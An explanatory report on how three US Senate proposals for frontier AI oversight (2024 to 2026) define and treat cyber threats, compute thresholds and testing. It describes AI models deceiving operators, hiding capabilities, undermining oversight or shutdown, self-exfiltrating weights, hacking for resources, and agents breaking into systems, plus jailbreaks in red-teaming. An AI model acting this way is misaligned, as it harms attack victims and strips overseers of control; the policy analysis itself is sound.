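# Cyber threats in US Senate proposals for overseeing frontier AI, 2024 to 2026

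## The three Senate proposals and the terms needed to read them

Between April 2024 and September 2025, United States senators of both parties put forward three proposals for federal oversight of the most powerful artificial intelligence models. Congress has not enacted any of them. They differ on how the government should test a model, whether an agency could stop a company from releasing it, and how they treat cyberattacks. The first two list cyber threats alongside biological, chemical and nuclear ones. The third never uses the word "cyber" and does not name any class of weapon of mass destruction, so it covers cyberattacks only through broader terms, such as threats to critical infrastructure.

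### One letter and two bills

The earliest proposal is a short framework that Mitt Romney (Republican, Utah), Jack Reed (Democrat, Rhode Island), Jerry Moran (Republican, Kansas) and Angus King (independent, Maine) set out in a letter on 16 April 2024. They wrote to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group, a few senators who were then collecting ideas for AI legislation. Senator Reed's office, in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, presented it as the first congressional framework to deal only with the extreme risks of future AI models. Romney hoped it would be "a starting point for discussion", and the four asked for comments by 17 May. The framework covers the sale of computing hardware and the training and release of models, but it leaves open which agency would be in charge. It is not a bill, so the Senate never had anything to vote on, and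 it has no legal force. The online archive that holds AGORA's copy of the *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) mistakenly labels it "enacted".

Eight months later the same four senators, joined by Maggie Hassan (Democrat, New Hampshire), turned the framework into a bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S.5616), which they introduced on 19 December 2024. Senator Hassan's office traced the bill directly to the framework in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce, with a $50 million authorization and a Senate-confirmed under secretary. Commerce would have had 180 days to set up the office, and the under secretary a year from enactment to issue the main standards and design the evaluation.

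The Senate referred S.5616 to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, but the 118th Congress ended fifteen days after the bill's introduction. A Congress lasts two years, and a bill that has not become law by its end lapses. A sponsor who wants to try again must reintroduce it under a new number. Romney left the Senate when the 118th Congress ended, and no senator appears to have reintroduced the bill in the 119th.

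Two different senators, Josh Hawley (Republican, Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat, Connecticut), introduced the third proposal, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S.2938), on 29 September 2025. The Senate also sent this bill to the Commerce Committee. S.2938 would create a compulsory testing program in the Department of Energy, mainly to give Congress evidence for permanent rules later, whereas S.5616 would have set up a standing regulator. The Secretary of Energy would have 90 days to start the program and 360 days to send Congress a plan for those rules, with yearly updates after that. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

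A third senator, Marsha Blackburn (Republican, Tennessee), joined as a cosponsor on 19 March 2026, according to the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk. *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), a post on the blog Chemical Facility Security News, said her support might matter because she sits on the Commerce Committee and chairs a subcommittee. It added that opposition from the AI industry might still stop the bill, and that the bill provides no new money.

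The bill's progress since then is a little unclear. In June 2026, the LegisLetter tracker's page *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* still showed the original referral as the latest action. A page with the same title on The Lobby News instead lists hearings in the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. The Senate referred the bill to a different committee, so the entry may be an error or may refer to a hearing on the general subject.

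In mid-September 2026, the sponsors of S.2938 were still asking congressional leaders for a vote, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. By then their argument was about hacking. They cited "rogue AI agent swarms" that had broken into public websites and systems, and warned of havoc on "our cyber infrastructure", although the bill does not contain the word "cyber". It lapses on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

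### What the texts regulate

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Capability is hard to write into a statute, so all three texts define the class mainly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Each sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. S.5616 also defines a "covered data center" as a facility with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A facility of exactly that size, running at its maximum without a break, would reach the threshold in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs fall well short of the theoretical maximum and would take longer. S.5616 calls a model in this class a "covered frontier artificial intelligence model", and S.2938 calls it an "advanced artificial intelligence system".

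Training produces the model weights, a very large set of learned numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on other machines, where the developer can't see how it is used. Some developers keep their weights private and sell access over the internet, while others publish them and cannot take them back. Both bills define "deploy" as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody, which covers both selling access and publishing the weights. A company that uses a model only on its own premises has not deployed it.

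CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, the usual classes of weapons of mass destruction. A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The 2024 framework covers biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, but not radiological ones. S.5616 covers all four CBRN classes and cyber.

Red-teaming is structured adversarial testing. The testers play the part of hostile users and try to draw harmful outputs or unwanted behavior from a model. A red team that works on cyber risk might, for example, ask a model to find a flaw in a piece of software and write code to exploit it, then record how far the model gets and which of its safeguards hold. Under S.5616 the term covers CBRN and cyber risks and nothing else. S.2938 has no definition of its own, but it calls for red teams as skilled as "sophisticated malicious actors" and for tests at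 least as hard as the jailbreaks that a model would meet in real use. (A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse.)

### Licenses, reviews and reporting duties

Much of the disagreement over AI oversight is about which legal tool the government should have, and the quickest way to tell the tools apart is to ask what happens if the agency does nothing. Under a license, the company cannot sell the product until the agency approves it, as with prescription drugs in the United States. Under a review, the agency may examine the product and object to it, but the company may go ahead unless the agency acts. A reporting duty is weaker still. The company must give the agency certain information, but may then go ahead even if the agency disapproves.

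The 2024 framework would require a license. S.5616 would impose a less strict requirement, a review that could end in a ban on release, along with several reporting duties. S.2938 would bar a developer from deploying a frontier model unless it took part in the Energy Department's program and handed over what the department requested. The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that had cooperated fully could release a model that tested badly.

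### Two meanings of "cyber"

The word "cyber" covers two worries in these texts, and a reader who runs them together will misjudge what each proposal does.

One worry is attacks made with a model or by it. A criminal might use a model to write malicious code, or an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools with little or no human direction) might break into a computer system that nobody told it to enter. The other worry is an attack on the developer to steal the model. For example, a foreign intelligence service might break into the company's network and copy the weights.

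The 2024 framework covers both the cyber risks models pose and the security of the models themselves. Developers would have to build in safeguards against cyber risk and separately meet cybersecurity standards so that their models "are not leaked prematurely or stolen". S.5616 also covers both, but uses nearly the same phrase for each. Its new office would oversee risks from models that relate to "cybersecurity threats", while the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal body for civilian cyber defense, would develop "cybersecurity standards" to safeguard model weights.

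S.2938's testing program would measure the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which can include attacks of the first kind. The bill's list of these incidents includes weaponization by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure and loss of control over a system. The bill places no duty on developers concerning theft, although it lets the Energy Department ask for their model weights.

The two worries are connected because weak security at a developer can lead to attacks on others. A thief who has the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. But a rule against one does little about the other, since a developer could guard its weights perfectly and still sell the public a model that writes working attack code.

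### The texts side by side

The framework listed four options for the oversight body: an interagency committee modeled on the one that screens foreign investment, the Department of Commerce, the Department of Energy, or a new agency. Of the two bills that followed, S.5616 assigned oversight to Commerce and S.2938 assigned it to Energy.

| Text | Cyber wording | Testing | Control over release | Reporting | Lead agency |
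|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 framework | One of four named threats | Evaluation before release; tester not named | Tiered license | Notice before training | Undecided; four options |
| S.5616 (2024) | "Cyber risks" beside CBRN; no definition | Developer runs a federal evaluation | Optional 90-day review; power to prohibit | Test results, safeguards, security measures | Commerce |
| S.2938 (2025) | Word absent; broader terms only | Compulsory federal program | No release without taking part | Code, data and weights on request | Energy |

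### The position in December 2026

In December 2026 the United States still had no federal statute on frontier AI, only voluntary arrangements. Executive Order 14409 offers developers an optional federal review before release. In August the Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) argued that a statutory framework was needed, and warned that customers might turn to Chinese models if access to American ones seemed to depend on a "black-box" government process. In September President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. The accord is also voluntary, according to an Associated Press report that the television station WPXI carried in December.

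Attempts to legislate that autumn made no progress. House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that his chamber would not act on AI before the election, as Solender reported, and Trump called the fear of AI taking over the world a hoax. Bipartisan Senate talks had stalled by 29 September, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, thought it unclear whether senators could introduce a joint bill before the election. Two days later, Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reported that a Republican objection had blocked an AI safety bill by Mark Warner (Democrat, Virginia).

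On 3 November 2026, Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress for the first time since 2023 (NPR, *Democrats win full control of Congress*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists their majorities as of 1 December as 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. The new members take their seats on 3 January 2027, the day S.2938 lapses.

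These large majorities are still too small for Democrats to make law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans. They would need many more to override a veto, which takes two thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes. Trump has already threatened to use the veto against the Democratic agenda, although he also told Politico that he did not want to spend two years "vetoing everything", as AP reported in *Democratic sweep of Congress ushers in a new era*.

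In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expected the next Congress to take up frontier model safety and cybersecurity, the latter especially because of that year's breaches by AI agents. One bill it listed, from Hawley and Chris Murphy (Democrat, Connecticut), would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents. It is hard to judge whether any such bill can gather enough support. The report that WPXI carried found no clear consensus on the core of a final law, and lawmakers had not settled whether federal rules should override state rules.

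## How the texts name cyber threats, and whether they belong beside weapons of mass destruction

If the next Congress takes up hacking by AI models, its drafters will first have to decide what counts as a cyber threat. They can copy little from the three earlier texts, because the two from 2024 don't define "cyber" and the broader terms in S.2938 cover only some cyberattacks.

### Weapons, threats, risks and capabilities

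The framework lists "biological, chemical, cyber, and nuclear threats" among the extreme risks of future models. In their accompanying letter of April 2024, the senators described the same four risks as the development of biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. "Threats" is the broader term. A program that shuts down a power station is a cyber weapon by almost any definition, but few people would use that term for an email that tricks an office clerk into giving away a password, even though it is a cyber threat. A model that was good at writing such emails would fall under the framework's wording but probably not the letter's.

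The senators did not define "extreme" or give a number of deaths or amount of damage at which a cyber threat would qualify. A definition might settle whether cyber threats belong beside weapons of mass destruction. The evaluation for a license would consider only the four named risks, and the oversight body would study any new ones and report on them to Congress.

S.5616 uses five different phrases for cyber.

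| Phrase | Where S.5616 uses it | What it could include |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapons | Findings | Code that damages or disables systems; probably not a phishing email |
| Cyber capabilities | Definition of a covered model | Any skill in computer security, including finding flaws in order to fix them |
| Cybersecurity threats | Purposes of the new office | Attacks on computer systems generally, perhaps including attacks on the developer |
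| Cyber threat | Baseline risk | Something a person can create, such as malware |
| Cyber risks | Red-teaming, evaluation, review and the power to prohibit release | All of the above, and possibly faulty code that a model writes by mistake |

The last row matters most because the provisions on testing and on blocking a release use the phrase "cyber risks". In ordinary English, a cyber risk doesn't need an attacker who uses the model. If a bank's programmers ask a model for help with a login page and the code it writes has a security flaw, the bank has a cyber risk. The sponsors almost certainly didn't want a national security office to deal with every coding error, since the bill's findings are about terrorists and hostile states. But they left the under secretary to decide, through regulations and scoring rubrics, which cyber risks the bill covers.

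The phrase "to national security" narrows the term, but only for the under secretary's power to prohibit a release. The clauses on testing lack the phrase, so a developer would have had to test for cyber risks of every size, while the office could have blocked a model only over risks serious enough to threaten the country.

The sponsors' own terms are no clearer. The press release from Senator Hassan's office uses cyber "threats" in its first sentence, cyber "risks" in Romney's statement and cyber "weapons" in the background notes.

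Loose wording has some merit, because attack methods change quickly and a statute that listed today's methods would soon be out of date. But the drafters could have defined cyber risk by its effects, such as deaths or the loss of electricity to a city, which change much less than methods do.

### The terms in S.2938

S.2938 is built around the "adverse AI incident", which is an incident relating to an AI system that involves at least one of the following:

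- a loss-of-control scenario;
- a risk that a foreign adversary, a designated foreign terrorist group or some other adversary of the US government will weaponize the system;
- a threat to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure;
- a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets;
- scheming behavior;
- an attempt at any of these.

The bill defines two of these terms. In a loss-of-control scenario, an AI system acts against its instructions or programming, breaks rules set by its designers or operators, changes its own safety constraints without permission, goes beyond its intended scope, pursues unintended goals, undermines oversight or shutdown mechanisms, or behaves in some other unpredictable way that is "harmful to humanity". Scheming behavior means that the system deceives its designers or operators, for instance by hiding what it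 can do.

A cyberattack could come under this definition by several routes, and each depends on a different fact about the attack.

Whether an attack counts as weaponization depends on who the attacker is. Federal regulations list the foreign adversaries, and the State Department designates the terrorist groups, so those two classes are fairly clear. The third class, "another adversary of the United States Government", is undefined, and a criminal gang that seeks money from anyone who will pay does not obviously belong to it.

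Whether a cyberattack counts as an attack on critical infrastructure depends on its target, regardless of who carries it out. S.2938 uses the definition of critical infrastructure in a 2001 act. That definition covers systems and assets so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, the national economy, or national public health or safety.

The bill defines loss of control by how the model behaves, and its definition is very broad. Of the seven behaviors it lists, only the catch-all mentions harm. Read literally, the other six would include a chatbot answering in English after its operator had told it to use French. A lawyer could argue that the word "otherwise" in the catch-all implies harm to humanity in all seven, but that reading would exclude nearly everything short of a catastrophe, including most hacking.

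The clause on attempts extends all of these routes to failed attacks. For example, an AI agent's attempt to enter a power company's network counts even if a firewall stops it.

### A hospital and a shop

Two invented cases show how much the wording matters. In the first, criminals use a frontier model to write ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. They lock a hospital's records, and the hospital has to turn ambulances away. In the second, criminals use the same model to break into a small clothing shop's website and copy its customers' card numbers. Neither gang is connected to a foreign government.

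All three proposals regulate models rather than punishing the hackers. Their wording determines whether federal oversight of a model would have to consider its ability to help with attacks like these.

The hospital case probably counts as an extreme cyber threat under the 2024 framework, but the shop case probably doesn't. Under S.5616 both are cyber risks in the ordinary sense, so the federal evaluation should cover the skills behind both. The power to prohibit release is harder to apply. Ransomware that could lock hundreds of hospitals at once would threaten national security, whereas an attack on one hospital might not, and the theft of a shop's card numbers would not. But the under secretary would be judging the model, and a model that can break into a shop's network may also be able to break into a defense contractor's, a capability that could justify a ban.

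S.2938 gives stranger results. The hospital case could count as a threat to critical infrastructure, though it is arguable whether losing one hospital would have a debilitating effect on the nation's health. If the gang worked for a hostile state, the case could also count as weaponization. The shop case could count only as loss of control, because the shop is not critical infrastructure and its attackers are not adversaries of the government. If the developer had trained the model to refuse to help with hacking and the criminals got around this with a jailbreak, the model would have broken a rule its designers set, which is a loss-of-control scenario on a literal reading. If the developer had never set such a rule, the same theft with the same model would not count. If an AI agent had broken into the shop without anyone asking it to, the case would plainly count, however small the damage.

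These gaps might matter little to a determined tester, because breaking into a shop's database takes much the same skills that a foreign intelligence service would want. The Energy Department could therefore test hacking ability thoroughly under the heading of weaponization, but the bill would not require it to. An energy secretary who cared mainly about labor markets or superintelligence could run a program with very little cyber testing and still comply. S.5616 names cyber risks, so its evaluation would have to include them.

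### The evidence the 2024 sponsors cited

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 had put cyber beside weapons of mass destruction before the sponsors did, as the senators noted in their letter. It required the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidance on evaluating cyber and biological harms, and the Energy Department to build tools to test whether a model's outputs might lead to CBRN or cyber threats.

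The senators devoted one paragraph of the letter to cyber threats. They conceded that powerful models may help defenders but warned that attackers could use them to write custom malware and automate attacks at greater scale and speed. They quoted the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office, which expected AI to help make cyberattacks larger, faster and harder to detect. They also quoted Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, who said in July 2023 that it would not take attackers long to develop more powerful and customizable capabilities with AI.

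Both are forecasts by officials. On biology, the senators could point to research by the RAND Corporation, Gryphon Scientific and several university groups. They also described an experiment in which a model gave instructions for a dirty bomb. Their footnotes on cyber include an academic article, reports from two security companies and a paper from Europol, but the letter contains no measure of how much a model helps an attacker.

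The findings in S.5616 name eight bodies whose reports or senior officials had warned that AI could enable the development of "biological, chemical, cyber, radiological, or nuclear weapons", but this does not mean that each body warned about every weapon listed. The bill has no footnotes, but the senators had named the same eight bodies in their letter and given a source for each. The source for the Defense Department is the *2023 Biodefense Posture Review*, whose title suggests a focus on biological rather than cyber threats, and the source for the State Department is an advisory board's report on AI and arms control. The letter's version of the sentence also lacks the word "radiological", which the bill added without changing the list of bodies.

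At least two of the eight did mention cyber, listing it with chemical and biological threats. CyberScoop reported that Jen Easterly, who then led the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, asked an audience at Vanderbilt University in May 2023 to imagine AI giving terrorists and criminals the means to develop "cyber weapons, chemical weapons, bio weapons". Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory told a Senate committee that September that a small group with powerful enough AI tools could one day develop "a novel chemical, biological, or cyber threat".

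One of the sponsors, Angus King, co-chaired the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which began work on national cyber strategy in 2019. The Office of Senator Angus King, in *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2024), credited the commission with dozens of recommendations that had become law, including the creation of a National Cyber Director. King's experience may help explain why cyber was on the list, although his published statement on the framework mentions it only alongside the other three threats and gives no separate reason for including it.

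### The September 2023 hearing

Both the letter and the bill rely on a Senate subcommittee hearing of 19 September 2023, which Hassan chaired with Romney as the senior Republican. The transcript, the U.S. Senate's *Advanced Technology* (2023), contains little about cyberattacks.

The letter's footnote on the hearing cites one witness, Jeff Alstott of RAND. His written testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), mentioned cyberweapons in a single sentence, as one of several things that capable AI could hasten. He then turned to biology, where he thought a lone actor might eventually be able to cause a pandemic that killed millions. Of his six recommendations, two were about gene synthesis and one was about protecting models from theft, but none was specifically about AI-assisted hacking. When Hassan asked about terrorists and other non-state groups,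 Alstott called cyber and nuclear weapons "two obvious cases" in which such a group could cause great trouble. He said he would still direct most of his attention to biological weapons, because the physical barriers to making them are low.

Dewey Murdick, who directed Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gave cyber threats more weight. He told the senators that the growing number of information systems, including AI itself, gives attackers more ways in. He expected many of the threats from non-state groups to be cyberattacks, especially when a group aimed to cause disruption. But he was describing a familiar problem that was getting worse. In his written testimony, Murdick (2023) mentioned phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) in the same sentence as disinformation, methamphetamine production and human trafficking.

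Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies chose weaponized drones, biological pathogens and forged media as the three threats to discuss, leaving out cyberattacks. *Advanced Technology*, the written version of his testimony, mentions ransomware only as an example of a crime that was technically possible long before it became common.

The hearing is good evidence that experts wanted federal oversight of the most capable models and feared AI-assisted biological attacks, but weak evidence for treating cyber threats as an equal danger. Interest in cyber threats was much greater by 2026, when a U.S. House letter on software flaws discovered by AI cited Anthropic's assessment of the hacking abilities of its model Claude Mythos Preview. That letter, too, listed cyber capabilities beside CBRN ones.

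### Does cyber belong on the list?

The list of risks in S.5616 imposed a duty but also set a limit, because the under secretary could not have required developers to use the federal evaluation to test for any risk outside it. Without cyber threats on the list, there would have been no compulsory federal tests of hacking ability.

One argument for including cyber threats is their scale. Wray and the Homeland Security analysts both expected AI to let attackers do more at once, and Stevens thought a small group might achieve what once took a large one. Software also costs almost nothing to copy, so a single working attack can reach thousands of victims. Attacks on critical infrastructure, such as a power grid or a water system, can kill people who have never touched the computers involved. Easterly raised infrastructure again after leaving government, and FIA's *Easterly* (2025) reports her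 view that rapid technological change has left less time to fix old weaknesses in critical infrastructure and financial markets. States as well as criminals carry out cyberattacks, and the senators' worst case was that terrorists or hostile governments would use frontier models to cause widespread harm.

Alstott's testimony about biology suggests a further argument. He told the hearing that a group that knows how to make a nuclear bomb still has to find the fissile material, whereas information has been the last barrier to biological weapons. He didn't extend the argument to cyber, but it seems to apply there even more strongly, because an attacker who knows how to break into a system needs little more than a computer and a connection. A model that supplies this knowledge may remove most of the remaining difficulty.

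None of the three witnesses argued against grouping cyber threats with weapons of mass destruction, but their testimony provides much of the case against it. Allen called ransomware a widespread tactic of cybercriminals, and Murdick listed phishing, drug production and human trafficking among the threats that AI was already making worse. Ransomware and phishing are common, unlike nuclear attacks, and a category that includes all three is of little use to an official who has to decide what to ban.

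Cyberattacks also vary in severity, from a defaced website to a long blackout. So do some of the other listed weapons, which weakens this objection to grouping them together. A dirty bomb, for example, might contaminate a few streets and kill nobody. Victims of a cyberattack can often undo the damage, whereas nobody can undo a pandemic. A company with good backups can restore its files and repair the flaw that let the attackers in. But it cannot make stolen secrets secret again, and backups would not help a patient who died because the attack forced an ambulance to drive further.

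The hardest objection to answer is that defenders need the same skills as attackers. A security engineer has to find a flaw before repairing it, and a model that finds flaws for a criminal can also find them for the engineer. The senators admitted this in their letter, and Easterly, in the FIA report, called AI both the most powerful defensive tool available to American institutions and the fastest-moving threat. Biology has a similar problem, since vaccine researchers study dangerous pathogens, but cyber defenders are far more numerous and use attack techniques in their daily work. A rule that made developers remove a model's hacking skills would take those skills away from defenders, such as hospital security staff, as well as from criminals.

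On balance, grouping cyber threats with weapons of mass destruction is reasonable for the worst cyberattacks but misleading for nearly all others, which is an argument for keeping cyber on the list with a threshold of severity. S.5616 came close to setting one with the words "to national security" in its provision for prohibiting release, but the under secretary would still have had to decide where the threshold lay.

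### Models that act on their own

The other dispute about the list is over whether the attacker is a person or the model itself. Both 2024 texts are mainly about misuse, in which a person with bad intentions uses a model as a tool. On 17 May 2024, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, sent Romney's office comments on the framework. MIRI (2024) called the framework "an excellent first step" but objected that it left out the risks of "model autonomy", meaning harm that comes from a model's own behavior.

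MIRI's examples were a model that launches a cyberattack to obtain more resources or information, one that copies its own weights to another location (which MIRI called self-exfiltration), and one that manipulates its operators to pursue its own goals. A well-meaning user who understood the system well could still set off any of these, so safeguards against bad users would not be enough. MIRI added that OpenAI and Anthropic already recognized such risks in their safety policies and had promised to test for them.

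MIRI considered autonomy much harder to test for than misuse. In a misuse test, as MIRI described it, human experts identify the most dangerous actions, and the tester then checks whether the model can carry them out, alone or with a non-expert's help. To test for autonomy, the tester has to establish everything the model is capable of, which MIRI thought was beyond the science of the time. It still wanted the framework to require such tests, during development as well as before release, because a model could do harm while it was still in training or in use inside the company.

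Romney had probably heard the idea before. At the hearing eight months earlier, Hassan had raised the possibility of AI systems behaving in unintended ways while controlling critical infrastructure, and Alstott had listed "progressively more general intelligence" alongside bioweapons and cyber weapons.

S.5616 only partly met the objection. Its definition of red-teaming includes "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", but only those related to CBRN or cyber risks. A model that attacked a computer system on its own initiative would probably qualify, because the term cyber risks is vague enough to cover an attack whoever starts it. Deceiving an operator would not qualify unless it was connected to a listed risk. The bill's baseline also fits autonomous attacks poorly, because it measures what a person could do without the model, and an autonomous attack may involve no such person.

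S.2938 addresses MIRI's response much more directly, although the bill never mentions it. The bill's loss-of-control scenarios would include a model that hacks a system to get more resources, because it is pursuing goals its designers did not intend, and a model that copies itself elsewhere to escape oversight. The Energy Department's plan for Congress would also have to cover "self-replication capabilities". Manipulating the operators would count as scheming behavior if it involves deceit. These clauses are the bill's clearest connection to the AI agent intrusions of 2026.

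But the bill does not fully adopt MIRI's main recommendation. Its definition of a developer covers a company that has only begun to train a frontier model, so such a company would have to take part in the program. However, the bill does not say when the tests must take place. The Energy Department could examine a model during training, as MIRI wanted, or wait until the developer was ready to release it.

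## Which models the proposals would cover

A model's hacking ability does not affect whether any of the three proposals would cover it. The first test in all three is training compute, and a model trained with 10^26 operations or fewer is excluded, however dangerous it is. The framework's figure comes from Executive Order 14110.

### The tests, step by step

The framework and S.5616 apply a second test to models above the threshold. In AGORA's copy of the framework, the model must either be general-purpose and able to do a variety of tasks, or be intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. The U.S. Senate text of S.5616 keeps the general-purpose option, but the alternative is a model that the developer designed to produce outputs relating to biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or "cyber capabilities". S.5616 also requires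 that users in the United States can access the model.

S.2938 has only the compute test. Under the U.S. Senate text, any AI system above 10^26 operations is an advanced system, whatever its purpose.

A model can meet the second test in the 2024 texts either by being general-purpose or by having one of the listed purposes, so the list matters only for models above the threshold that are not general-purpose. There are probably very few of these, since a developer who spends that much on training usually wants a model that can do many things. Including cyber in the list therefore adds almost nothing to the proposals' coverage.

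None of the three proposals would cover a small model that a criminal group trained from scratch solely to break into office networks, if training used 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold. If a security company used 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model that finds and repairs flaws in its customers' software, the framework would cover the model because of its intended use, and S.5616 would cover it because its outputs relate to cyber capabilities, provided Americans can use it. Neither of these purpose tests distinguishes attack from defense. S.2938 would cover the model based on compute alone.

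S.2938's simpler rule avoids arguments about what a developer intended, but it would also cover a very large model that only forecasts the weather.

### Counting the operations

Engineers usually estimate training compute by multiplying three numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text the model learns from, often a word or part of one. The 6 is there because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and about four more when the training software works out how to adjust that parameter.

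For a model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens, for example, the estimate is 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 1.02 × 10^26, which is just over the threshold. With 16 trillion tokens, the estimate would be 9.6 × 10^25 and the model would not be covered.

Many recent models use only a small share of their parameters for each token, so the formula should count only those. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes one such "mixture-of-experts" model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates 49 billion at a time. DeepSeek-AI trained it on 33 trillion tokens. The bills count operations, and inactive parameters add none. With the active parameters alone, the estimate is 9.7 × 10^24 operations, about a tenth of the threshold. Counting all the parameters would give 3.2 × 10^26, well over the threshold.

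S.5616 counts the "total quantity" of compute but does not say whether that includes failed runs and experiments. Neither bill addresses developers who use a large model to write training material for a small one. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) raises this as a general problem in measuring training compute. If the large model's compute doesn't count toward the small one's total, a developer could transfer much of a covered model's capability to one that no proposal covers.

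### Does compute track capability?

The case for a compute threshold is mostly practical. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts but can't test a model's hacking ability until the model exists. A high threshold also exempts small companies, and the sponsors of S.5616 wrote that new requirements should not keep new entrants out. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, considers training compute a useful proxy for capability because benchmark results tend to rise with it.

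The relation between compute and capability changes over time. Epoch AI publishes compute estimates alongside its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Model | First published | Estimated training compute | Above 10^26? | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | Yes | 139.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | Yes | 137.6 |
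| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | Yes | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | No | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | February 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | No | 148.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | No | 149.7 |

All three models above the threshold score lower than the three below it. The gap between Grok 4 and the others is within Epoch AI's margin of error, but the gap between GPT-4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro is not. GPT-4.5 used about 39 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The models below the threshold are newer and their developers had better methods, so these scores don't show that compute is useless to developers.

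Epoch AI's explanation for GPT-5 is that OpenAI put more effort into post-training, which refines a model that has already learned from a large body of text. Around September 2024, three months before S.5616 was introduced, researchers found ways to teach models to reason at length. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let a developer get the same performance with about a tenth of the compute in the first stage of training. It also found that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Three times its estimate for GPT-4 is about 6.3 × 10^25, so a 10^26 threshold would have missed most of the best models of that period.

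The compute threshold may now cover the leading models. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs once the company had learned to scale up post-training, and thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch's table has no compute figures for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.6, so outsiders can't easily check which recent models meet the threshold.

The index measures general ability, so a model could be better or worse at hacking than its score suggests. No public study seems to plot training compute directly against hacking skill.

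### Computation at the time of use, and tools

A user can also make a model more capable without adding to its training compute, by letting it reason for longer or giving it better tools. S.2938 defines "computing power" to include the resources for running a model, but its threshold counts only the computing power the developer used in training.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller sibling of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, which works out to about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, a quarter of the larger model's total. DeepSeek-AI found that it achieved results comparable to V4-Pro's on reasoning tasks when it could use more tokens to work through a problem, but it still trailed on the hardest agentic tasks. Longer reasoning can therefore replace some training, but perhaps not enough for a long and complicated attack.

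There is less evidence on tools. In *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), the model Kimi K3 acted as a researcher and tried to improve another AI agent. When it could change only the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work, the agent's score on a set of programming problems rose from 32.9% to 38.0%, but its score on a set of command-line tasks stayed at 8.9%. When Kimi K3 could also change the training, it left the harness unchanged and raised the programming score to 51.7%. These were software tasks rather than attacks, and the results suggest that a better harness helps with only some kinds of work.

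### The open-weight lag

The threshold's biggest gap in coverage may be among open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compares two of these, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with earlier closed models and puts them 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

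AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a website, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February. DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI then tested the models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not itself been at the frontier. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was therefore more than seven months behind the frontier on long attacks, and the headline range fits GLM-5.2 better. AISI gave the long attacks less weight because it had fewer of them.

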